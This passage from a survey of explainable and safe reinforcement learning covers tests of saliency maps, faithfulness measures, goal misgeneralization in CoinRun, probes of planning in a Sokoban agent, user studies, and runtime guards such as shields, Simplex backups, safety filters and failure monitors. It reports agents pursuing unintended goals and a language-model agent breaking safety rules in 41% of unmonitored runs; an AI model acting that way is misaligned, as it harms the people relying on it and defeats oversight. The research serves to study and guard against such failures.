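Summaries select a few moments for a person to watch. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) ranks states by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, much as VIPER weights its training examples. The gap is 0 at junction 1 and 9 − (−1) = 10 at junction 2.

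| Method | Question | Junction 1, right turn | Junction 2, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of the picture affect the output? | The arrow | The arrow |
| Shapley values for behaviour | How much did each feature raise the probability of this turn? | Arrow 0.25, distance 0.25 | Arrow 0.25, distance 0.25 |
| Shapley values for the outcome | How much did each feature add to the return? | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
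| Shapley values for the prediction | How much did each feature change the forecast? | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Reward decomposition | Which part of the reward favours this turn? | None | Arriving |
| Counterfactual state | What change would alter the turn? | A left arrow | A right arrow |
| Summary | Is this moment worth watching? | No | Yes |

### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

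Anyone can check these answers in a small example, where the policy is known, but researchers seldom checked them for real networks. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Only three came with further evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then turned three such hypotheses into predictions. If a saliency map highlights an object because the agent has learned to recognise and respond to it, the highlighting should follow the object when it moves. They tested this in Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets a tester set the game's state directly.

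The best-known hypothesis concerned Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often clear a tunnel through the bricks, and the saliency map highlights it, so people inferred that the agent aims at tunnels. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency on the tunnel weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The general claim was therefore wrong, though the agent may still have aimed at tunnels in the places where it usually made them.

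In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was about as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. When the researchers reset, randomised or froze the displayed score, or made it count down, the agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, but not how the agent used it or which changes would do harm.

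The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient when they come close. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency were significantly correlated for only two of the five enemies, with opposite signs. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. They tested two games and one training algorithm from before 2020, so their results don't show how often saliency maps mislead people about newer controllers.

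### Removing what an explanation calls important

Cheng and colleagues describe a more general test. The tester removes the features or time steps that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the controller's performance falls. A larger fall counts as a more faithful explanation, provided that the tester removes the same amount for every explanation method. The tester can also remove the lowest-ranked features, which should have little effect on performance.

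A tester can remove a time step by replacing the controller's action with a random one. For the car, a random turn at junction 2 cuts the average return for the whole drive from 8 to 3, while a random turn at junction 1 does not lower it. This supports a summary that selects junction 2. But a saliency map that highlights the arrow at junction 1 would get no credit on this test, although the arrow decided that turn. Because a fall in performance is evidence about outcomes, a tester checking an explanation of behaviour has to measure whether the action changes.

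Performance may also fall because the altered input is unlike anything in training. Hooker and co-workers avoided this problem for image classifiers by retraining the network on images with the features removed. For a controller, retraining produces a different policy, so the result may not apply to the original policy.

Researchers can also test explanations by using them to improve an agent. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers identified critical steps with different explanation methods, refined an agent using each method's steps, and compared the resulting performance. An explanation can do well on this test by helping training, even if it is inaccurate about the original policy.

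### Predicting what the controller will do

An accurate explanation should help its reader predict the controller's actions in new situations. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this idea in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, using Crafter, an open-world game that requires long-term planning. They used different rewards to train three policies, one that seeks diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question, such as why the policy makes a pickaxe instead of a sword.

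A language model writes the explanation, usually with access to Shapley estimates, counterfactual states and HIGHLIGHTS summaries. A reader model, also a language model, then derives five predictions from the explanation. Each prediction consists of a change to the situation and the action the policy should then take. A program makes the change, runs the policy and checks whether its action matches the prediction.

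| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 20% |
| Language model without tools | 14% |
| Language model with tools | 17% |
| The same, after reflecting on its own draft | 18% |
| The same, after testing its claims on the policy | 46% |

The last method, which Kim and colleagues call FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and looks for a test that could refute each one. For a claim that the policy makes a stone pickaxe because it plans to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron from the state and check whether the policy still makes the pickaxe. It then drops or rewrites any claim that fails. All the explanations written by language models scored at least 96% for fluency, so fluency did not indicate which ones were accurate.

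The gap between 18% and 46% is large, but it may overstate FAX's advantage. Both FAX and the benchmark work by editing a state and running the policy, so FAX can report the results of edits similar to those the reader model will propose. Kim and colleagues did not compare FAX with a method that makes as many extra queries but doesn't aim them at particular claims. The reader model derives the tests from the explanation, so an explanation that makes only simple claims may also get easier tests. No people took part, so the scores don't show whether a human reader would predict the policy any better.

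General knowledge can also raise scores on a prediction test. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, where random guessing would score 50%. A language model that used no explanation tools scored 74%, compared with 70% for FAX, presumably because it could guess what any sensible model would predict. Such guesses are less useful for the three Crafter policies, which have different goals in the same game.

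### Why the measures disagree

Two tests can give the same explanation opposite scores. Imagine a second car, which turns right if it sees either a right arrow or a distance of 10 miles, and otherwise chooses at random. At junction 1 it sees both and turns right, and someone explains the turn by the arrow. The explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because the car still turns right when it sees only the arrow. Comprehensiveness is tested by removing only the arrow. The car still turns right because of the distance, so the explanation scores zero.

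In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that such conflicts are not just measurement errors. They prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Infidelity is the average squared error when the explanation is used to predict how much the output will change when the input changes.

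Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures for testing explanations in a common form and find that the measures differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. "The arrow was important" could mean that the turn depended on the arrow or that the arrow was enough to produce it. The researchers argue that no measure can be used to decide which meaning is right, so the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used. An engineer needs comprehensiveness to find out whether losing a sensor would change the action, and sufficiency to find out whether that sensor alone could produce it.

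Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice listing the two largest reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons named. An explanation of a crash could go wrong in the same way if the crash required two conditions at once.

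Shanklin and colleagues studied prediction models, which produce a single output. Someone testing a controller also has to choose whether to measure the next action or the return over many steps, as in the example of the arrow at junction 1.

### Agents that ignored the coin

None of the measures above tests what goal a controller has learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles. The agent had kept its skills, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, even though the reward was correct.

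Recordings from training could not have revealed whether the network had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level, because the two were always in the same place. Every successful run fitted both goals equally well, and so would any further runs. A saliency map of the network's value estimates didn't settle the question either, since it highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers could tell the two goals apart by moving the coin.

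They then made the wall passable to test whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall. The agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates values, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. The policy and the critic had ended up with different goals, even though the critic's estimates had guided the policy's training. An explanation built on those estimates, such as a reward decomposition or a HIGHLIGHTS summary, could therefore misdescribe what the policy does.

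Counting collected coins can hide the fact that an agent has learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin, because it will hit many coins on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting such wrongly learned goals, a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, hardly more than a baseline agent's 56%.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. As with the lava grid in the previous section, this remedy requires someone to think of moving the goal first.

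Training sometimes leaves an agent's goal ambiguous, with no obvious right interpretation. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether the goal was the colour or the shape. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

### Changing the network's internal activity

In the coin experiments, researchers changed the game and observed the agent. The results show which goal fits the agent's behaviour, but not how the network produces that behaviour. To study the mechanism, researchers can change the network's activity without changing the game.

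In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game or search procedure. But Guez and colleagues had found in 2019 that agents of this type act as if they plan, and later work found that they solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute. The agent might have been planning or following a large collection of good habits it had learned.

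Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would take the form of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They looked for these facts in three steps:

1. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from the network's activity. For each square, a probe multiplies the 32 activity values at that position by a list of weights for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board.
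2. They made the agent wait for five steps before moving. The probes' predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing, as one would expect if it were improving a plan. In some puzzles, the decoded route first led towards one target and then switched to another.
3. They added a probe's weights to the network's activity to write in a different plan. In puzzles with a short and a long route, they added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

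The probes' success shows only a correlation. The network's activity could contain traces of the coming moves that play no part in choosing them. If so, changing the traces should not change the moves. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after the change. For comparison, the researchers also added random weights of similar size.

| Layer of the network | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
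|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is good evidence that the decoded plan helps cause the agent's moves. The comparison with random weights is essential, because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. Results with random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so a few random changes must have worked often. The test used 200 puzzles for each kind of route, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

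An intervention like this doesn't show that the plan is the only cause. The box took its original route, or the agent failed the puzzle, in 19% to 44% of cases, so other activity may also matter. Adding weights can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

Sokoban is unusually convenient for testing whether a network plans. The network's layout matches the board, with one position for each square, so the researchers knew where to look, and they could also guess what a plan would consist of. A network that drives a car or moves a robot arm has no such squares, so researchers might probe for the wrong concept and find nothing even if the network did plan.

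Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in a chess network. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The interventions show that the agent uses a plan in Sokoban, but even there they set no upper limit on how often the plan is wrong.

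## Experiments on whether explanations help people

An accurate explanation helps only if its readers draw the right conclusions from it, and few researchers check whether they do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that Milani and co-workers surveyed 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found studies with human participants in only 16.

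### What an experiment can measure

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask participants how satisfied they are with it, how well they understood it or how much they trust the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that such ratings record opinions, and that researchers should also measure what people can do with an explanation. Someone can find an explanation clear and convincing, form a false belief about the agent, and still give a high rating because nothing has exposed the mistake.

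| Participant's task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Predict the next action | An explanation that names the action gives away the answer |
| Identify the agent's goal | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Identify its aim for the next few steps | Nobody has an agreed definition of such a sub-goal |
| Say what change would alter its action | A counterfactual explanation already contains the answer |
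| Find the cause of a failure | Researchers must know the true cause |
| Choose the better of two agents | Videos of the agents may be enough without an explanation |
| Decide when to take over | Some people take over whatever they have seen |

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a group that receives no explanation. If an agent is walking towards the only food in sight, most people will predict its next step without help. Gyevnar and Towers would keep the ratings as well, because comparing them with performance shows whether people know how much they understood.

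### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They recruited 100 people online and asked them to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

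| Explanation | Correct answers | Rated ease (1–5) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence nearly the same as the video, although the sentence led to about half as many correct answers. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but their answers with it were the second most accurate.

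Much of the forecast's success came from one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so participants could identify its goal from the minus sign. Their accuracy on the other three goals was close to chance. The video's success is also hard to interpret because the video showed the agent playing, and people who watched ordinary recordings might have done as well. The study did not include such a group.

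Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies, by Septon and co-workers and by Huber and co-workers, also found poor performance alongside high confidence. But in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations of a search-and-rescue team improved both people's answers and their ratings. Researchers who collect only ratings therefore can't tell whether high ratings came with good or poor performance.

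### Predicting the next move

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The agent worked in a simulated rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers' method fits a decision tree to the agent's behaviour and has a language model put the relevant branch into prose. They compared its explanations with the branch in template wording, a language model's explanation based on examples of the agent's behaviour, and a human expert's explanation.

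The odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high with the tree-based explanation as with none, which would take someone who is right half the time unaided to 80%. The odds with the tree-based explanation were also 14 times those with the example-based explanation and 18 times those with the template. These ratios suggest that the example-based and template explanations were worse than no explanation, though the researchers did not list this among their hypotheses. They found no significant difference between their explanations and the expert's, but with only 29 participants, they could easily have missed one.

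Participants' preferences only partly matched these results. They preferred the tree-based explanations to the template, but showed no significant preference for them over the example-based ones. They clearly preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although the two had led to similar accuracy. In interviews, some said they liked an example-based explanation even though they knew it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been right about a different agent.

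The explanations sometimes contained invented facts, and participants marked any statement they thought was false. The inventions had no significant effect on the accuracy of participants' predictions, which is possible if, for example, an explanation invents rubble in a distant room but names the right destination. Zhang, Guo and colleagues also conclude that people cannot reliably detect inventions, because participants' marks had no significant relation to them. This evidence is weak because the estimate is imprecise. The odds that participants marked an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained an invention, but the standard error allows anything from about 0.3 to 10 times.

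Even fewer experienced users have taken part. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, recruited eight people who had each played strategy games for over seven years. All eight correctly predicted how a game would develop when they had a diagram of how the numbers of different units affect one another, but only four did with Shapley values. If each person answered one question per method, four people's results differed between the methods, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The researchers call their evidence exploratory.

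### Finding the cause of a failure

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could work out why an agent failed to make coffee in a simple game world. The researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object that had always been in the same place during training. The 70 participants, recruited online, watched a video and four snapshots from it. They then chose which object had changed and how, from lists that allowed 16 combinations.

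For 37 of the 70 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of the scene the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. A reverse world model, a network trained to infer the earlier scene from an action and its result, produced the pictures. This group found the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the other 33, and both groups took about the same time. The figures were 86% and 33% when the researchers had moved an essential object, but 27% and 3% when they had removed an object the recipe did not need.

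The generated picture lets people look for the fault by spotting differences. This is a reasonable method, but a photograph-like view of the unaltered kitchen might have worked as well, and no group received one. The researchers had also trained the agent to be unusually brittle, so that a single change would make it fail.

Participants who saw the pictures reported more trust, even though both groups had watched the same agent fail four times. Some may have been rating the error reports rather than the agent, since one item asked whether they were wary of "the tool". If they were rating the agent, their trust rose without any improvement in its behaviour.

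*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) reports the experiment closest to an engineer's work. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for a planted fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car alongside, and then tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, which lets people request clips by describing how a clip should start and end. The other five watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which they could not control.

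Four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users named the exact trigger. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time. The students' reasoning is more informative than these counts. Three HIGHLIGHTS users had the right idea but abandoned it for a vaguer one, and several complained that they could not find clips to test their guesses. Most ASQ-IT users revised their first guess after requesting more clips, though one became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

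*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes other studies that used planted faults. Olson and colleagues hid the ship's position from an agent that played Space Invaders. After non-experts saw counterfactual states, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had non-experts repair a Super Mario agent using interactive explanations. Rachum and colleagues found no study that compared several explanation methods on the same set of planted faults.

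Evidence from engineers is even scarcer. None of the experiments described here had professional engineers look for a naturally occurring fault in a controller they were developing. Yet in a 2020 survey, Bhatt and co-workers found that the main users of explanations in deployed AI systems were engineers debugging their models.

Rachum and colleagues propose to fill part of this gap with a language model in the engineer's place. It would receive a broken agent and one explanation method, and try to repair the agent. The score would be

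(repaired performance − broken performance) / (sound performance − broken performance)

If a broken agent scores 40, a sound one 100 and the repaired one 85, the repair score is 0.75, because the repair recovers 45 of the 60 missing points. If the language model's repair score is 0.70 without an explanation method, the method's contribution is only 0.05. The researchers expect some methods to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. They had published the design but no results by August 2026. A method that helps a language model may not help a person.

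### Trust in good and bad agents

Trust is useful when people rely on good agents and not on bad ones. An experiment needs both kinds of agent, because if it tests only one, an increase in trust may be misplaced.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong. They showed most participants what a policy did in critical states, where the choice of action matters most, and told a comparison group only that the policy won 95% of its games. People who saw a wrong action trusted the policy less. But almost half of those who saw only correct actions still took control from the policy in a similar critical state. Omitting one of the critical states, which indicated that the policy had not learned that state's importance, did not significantly reduce trust.

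In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with 270 people and an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An attacker sometimes forced the agent to take bad actions, and in some versions a safety mechanism corrected them. Participants saw estimates of reward and risk at single moments, a graph of the agent's overall strategy, or the xSRL explanation, which combines the two. They said what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed, and they judged which of two agents was safer.

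| Explanation | Correct about unprotected agents | Correct about protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates at single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph of the strategy | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but xSRL's lead over the graph on protected agents could easily be chance. Each percentage in the first two columns comes from 90 people answering three questions each, so that lead is ten answers out of 270. The graph's lead over the single-moment estimates on unprotected agents is more convincing.

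The study had no group without explanations. Every participant also watched a video of the unprotected agent failing and one of the protected agent succeeding. Those videos were enough to identify the safer agent, but in one of the nine groups only 12 of 30 people chose correctly. In that group, 53% were highly confident, compared with 43% in a group where 80% chose correctly.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on well-placed trust. Its 280 participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid with coloured balls and lava. A program then proposed a new policy that matched the corrections more closely but could be better or worse overall. Most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. One group saw both policies on the board where the participants had made their corrections,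 and another saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most.

When the update was harmful overall, people who saw the high-contrast board judged it correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board. An update can fix the moves a person has corrected but do damage elsewhere, and the familiar board does not show that damage. The groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw (average ratings of 4.90 and 4.98).

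Participants then chose whether to play for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play. In the high-contrast group, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. No other group showed this difference.

The program found the high-contrast board by scoring both policies with the true reward, so it could simply have reported which policy is better. If the reward is wrong, as in the pit-seeking agent from the first section, the chosen board may make a harmful update look good.

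### Where people's results and faithfulness tests differ

The results for saliency maps agree with the tests in the previous section. Atrey and colleagues found that the maps did not support people's interpretations of them. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the most common answer based on a saliency map was wrong for all four goals. The maps led people towards particular wrong answers, which is worse than leaving them to guess.

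xSRL's graph predicted 43% of the unprotected agent's actions under attack, but only 32% to 34% of the protected agents' actions. Participants nevertheless answered more questions correctly about the protected agents. They may have relied on the videos, or the graph may have been right about risks and outcomes while missing the exact action. Either way, their good scores are not evidence that the graph describes the policy accurately.

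An accurate explanation can also be of little use. The sentence in the Ms. Pac-Man study correctly described the agent's next action, but people who read it identified the agent's goal hardly more often than if they had guessed.

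## Checking and overriding a controller while it runs

A team that can't prove that a network always acts safely may still be able to prove that a simpler guard will stop the network's unsafe actions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such a guard on the F-16 fighter, where the pilot is the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the aircraft dived. The guard detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

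The guard is easier to verify because it only has to keep the aircraft safe. Its proof covers the aircraft, the ground and the recovery manoeuvre, and holds for any command from the pilot or network, so a larger network doesn't make the proof harder.

A guard has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't be stopped in time. The guard must therefore keep the system in states from which it can stay safe forever, a smaller set than the states that break no rule now.

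### A shield on a small grid

A shield calculates those states in advance and blocks any action that might leave them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. The example here follows one by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A drone can fly one cell north or one cell east, but the wind may carry it diagonally north-east instead. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, and a drone that reaches row D has passed it. The shield works backwards from the building:

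1. Mark the three building cells.
2. Mark any other cell where, whichever action the drone takes, the wind could carry it into a marked cell. This adds 4A and 4B. From 4B, for example, flying north can end in 5C, and flying east can end in 5B.
3. Repeat with the new marks. This adds 3A, because north can end in 4B and east can end in 4A or 4B.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing, as the next one does here.

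The shield then allows an action only if every possible result is an unmarked cell.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | past | past | past | past | past |
| C | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north, east | north | marked | building |
| A | north, east | north | marked | marked | building |

The shield already blocks flying east in 2A, three cells from the building. Every unmarked cell before row D has at least one allowed action, and allowed actions lead only to unmarked cells. A drone that starts in an unmarked cell therefore never hits the building, whatever the network chooses.

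A shield can also enforce rules about timing. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank holds 100 litres, and its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

The shields for the tank, two grids and a simple driving task took two seconds or less to compute. Shielding did not lower the score in the video game Seaquest, and it usually sped up learning in the other tasks. In one of the grids, however, some shielded agents settled on a longer route than necessary. The shield also has to stay on after training, because an agent may never learn to avoid unsafe choices if the shield always replaces them.

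Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle billions of states, often after removing details that don't affect safety, but that real applications may need far more. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) reduces the work by analysing only the states that the system could reach soon, and tests this approach on a two-player version of the game Snake.

A large shield can be as hard to read as a network, so *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) explains the shield's decisions with decision trees several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

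### Shields that accept some risk

Blocking every action that could possibly end badly may leave a controller with little to do. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate each action's risk, which is the probability of an eventual failure if the controller takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of failure from s′)

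Suppose the wind diverts the drone 10% of the time. From 4B, the best choice is north, which hits the building with a probability of 10%. Flying east from 3B reaches 4B 90% of the time, so its risk is 9%. Flying east from 2A has a risk of 0.9%. A shield with a threshold of 5% therefore allows the flight east from 2A and blocks the one from 3B. In 4A, the risks are 19% for north and 100% for east. Neither meets the threshold, so Pranger and Könighofer's tool falls back on north, the less dangerous choice.

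The tool was tested on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, where the agent slipped sideways 10% of the time. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Agents without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. The tool lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small problems. Outside its built-in grids, someone has to write the model.

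A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose a controller makes four decisions, and each time one option has a 10% chance of disaster while the other is safe. A shield with a 10% threshold allows the risky option every time, because it calculates the risk of each action assuming safe behaviour afterwards. A controller that always takes the risky option has a 34% chance of disaster.

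*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk without restricting any safe policy. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a harmless door and a fatal one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal door only in the left room or only in the right room meets the limit, but one that takes it in both does not. The shield observes only the room the robot is in, so it must either block one of the acceptable policies or allow the unacceptable one.

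Heck and colleagues also built shields that do guarantee the limit and become less restrictive as they process more records of past behaviour. Their main drawback is that they can need very many records.

### A trusted backup controller

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s and hands control to a second controller when there is danger. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains, it has three parts: a high-performance controller, a safe but possibly slower backup, and a decision module that switches between them. Traditionally, engineers certify the backup and the decision module beforehand, and the high-performance controller can be an unverified neural network.

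Deciding when to switch to the backup controller is the hard part. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. Braking takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, and the car can travel 2 more metres before the next check. The module must therefore switch at least 27 metres from an obstacle. A larger margin is safer but interrupts the main controller more often.

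*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derived switching rules from a barrier certificate. In tests on a simulated microgrid (a small local electricity network), the rules switched controllers only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

In the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the network and to retrain it after it gives unsafe commands. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the backup during operation, so the backup doesn't have to be proved safe in advance. In that paper's simulations, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes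 gave unsafe commands.

### Changing an action as little as possible

A safety filter adjusts an unsafe action and does not hand over control. At each step, it finds the action closest to the controller's choice that still satisfies a safety condition. A common condition uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall and α is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. At 10 metres, the filter leaves a network command of 4 metres per second unchanged and reduces a command of 8 to 5. The distance always takes at least 1.4 seconds to halve, so it never reaches zero.

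This simple filter assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a heavy robot, h must also depend on its speed, or the filter may require more braking than the motors can provide.

### Predicting failures from the controller's own estimates

Shields, backups and filters need a model of how the system moves. SMARLA, a monitor by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, learns warning signs from test episodes instead. It uses the Q-values of a controller trained by Q-learning:

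1. Divide every Q-value by a width d and round up. States that give the same numbers for all actions count as one abstract state. In cart-pole, with d = 0.11, this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659.
2. As in STARLA, the search method described earlier, turn each test episode into a string of zeros and ones, here showing which abstract states it visited, and train a random forest to predict violations from it.
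3. During operation, update the string at every step and calculate a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the trees' predictions. Raise an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested one controller per task on 1,000 new episodes. In cart-pole, they counted a violation only when the cart left the track.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left at the alarm | Fewest steps left |
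|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 | 67 |
| Mountain car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 | 57 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 | 1 |

The false-alarm rate of 4.8% makes the highway result look much stronger than it is. Only 59 drives ended in a crash, so even if the monitor had flagged all of them, at least 44% of the flagged drives would have been safe. Some warnings also came only one step before the crash.

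Delaying the alarm until the lower end of the interval reached 50% removed all the false alarms in cart-pole, but it cut the shortest warning from 67 steps to 8. The researchers let every episode run to its end, so these figures show how much time there would have been to respond, but not whether responding would have worked.

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) points out that a monitor that checks only for broken safety rules warns too late. Its monitors also check the conditions of a certificate, and the violations they find become training data for repairing both the controller and the certificate.

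*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates a model of an agent's behaviour and uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. The agent in its tests was a language model acting in a simulated environment, not a reinforcement-learning controller. Without the ProbGuard monitor, the agent broke safety rules in 41% of runs and completed 59% of its tasks. When the monitor was set to prioritise safety, completion fell to 10%.

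### Unfamiliar inputs

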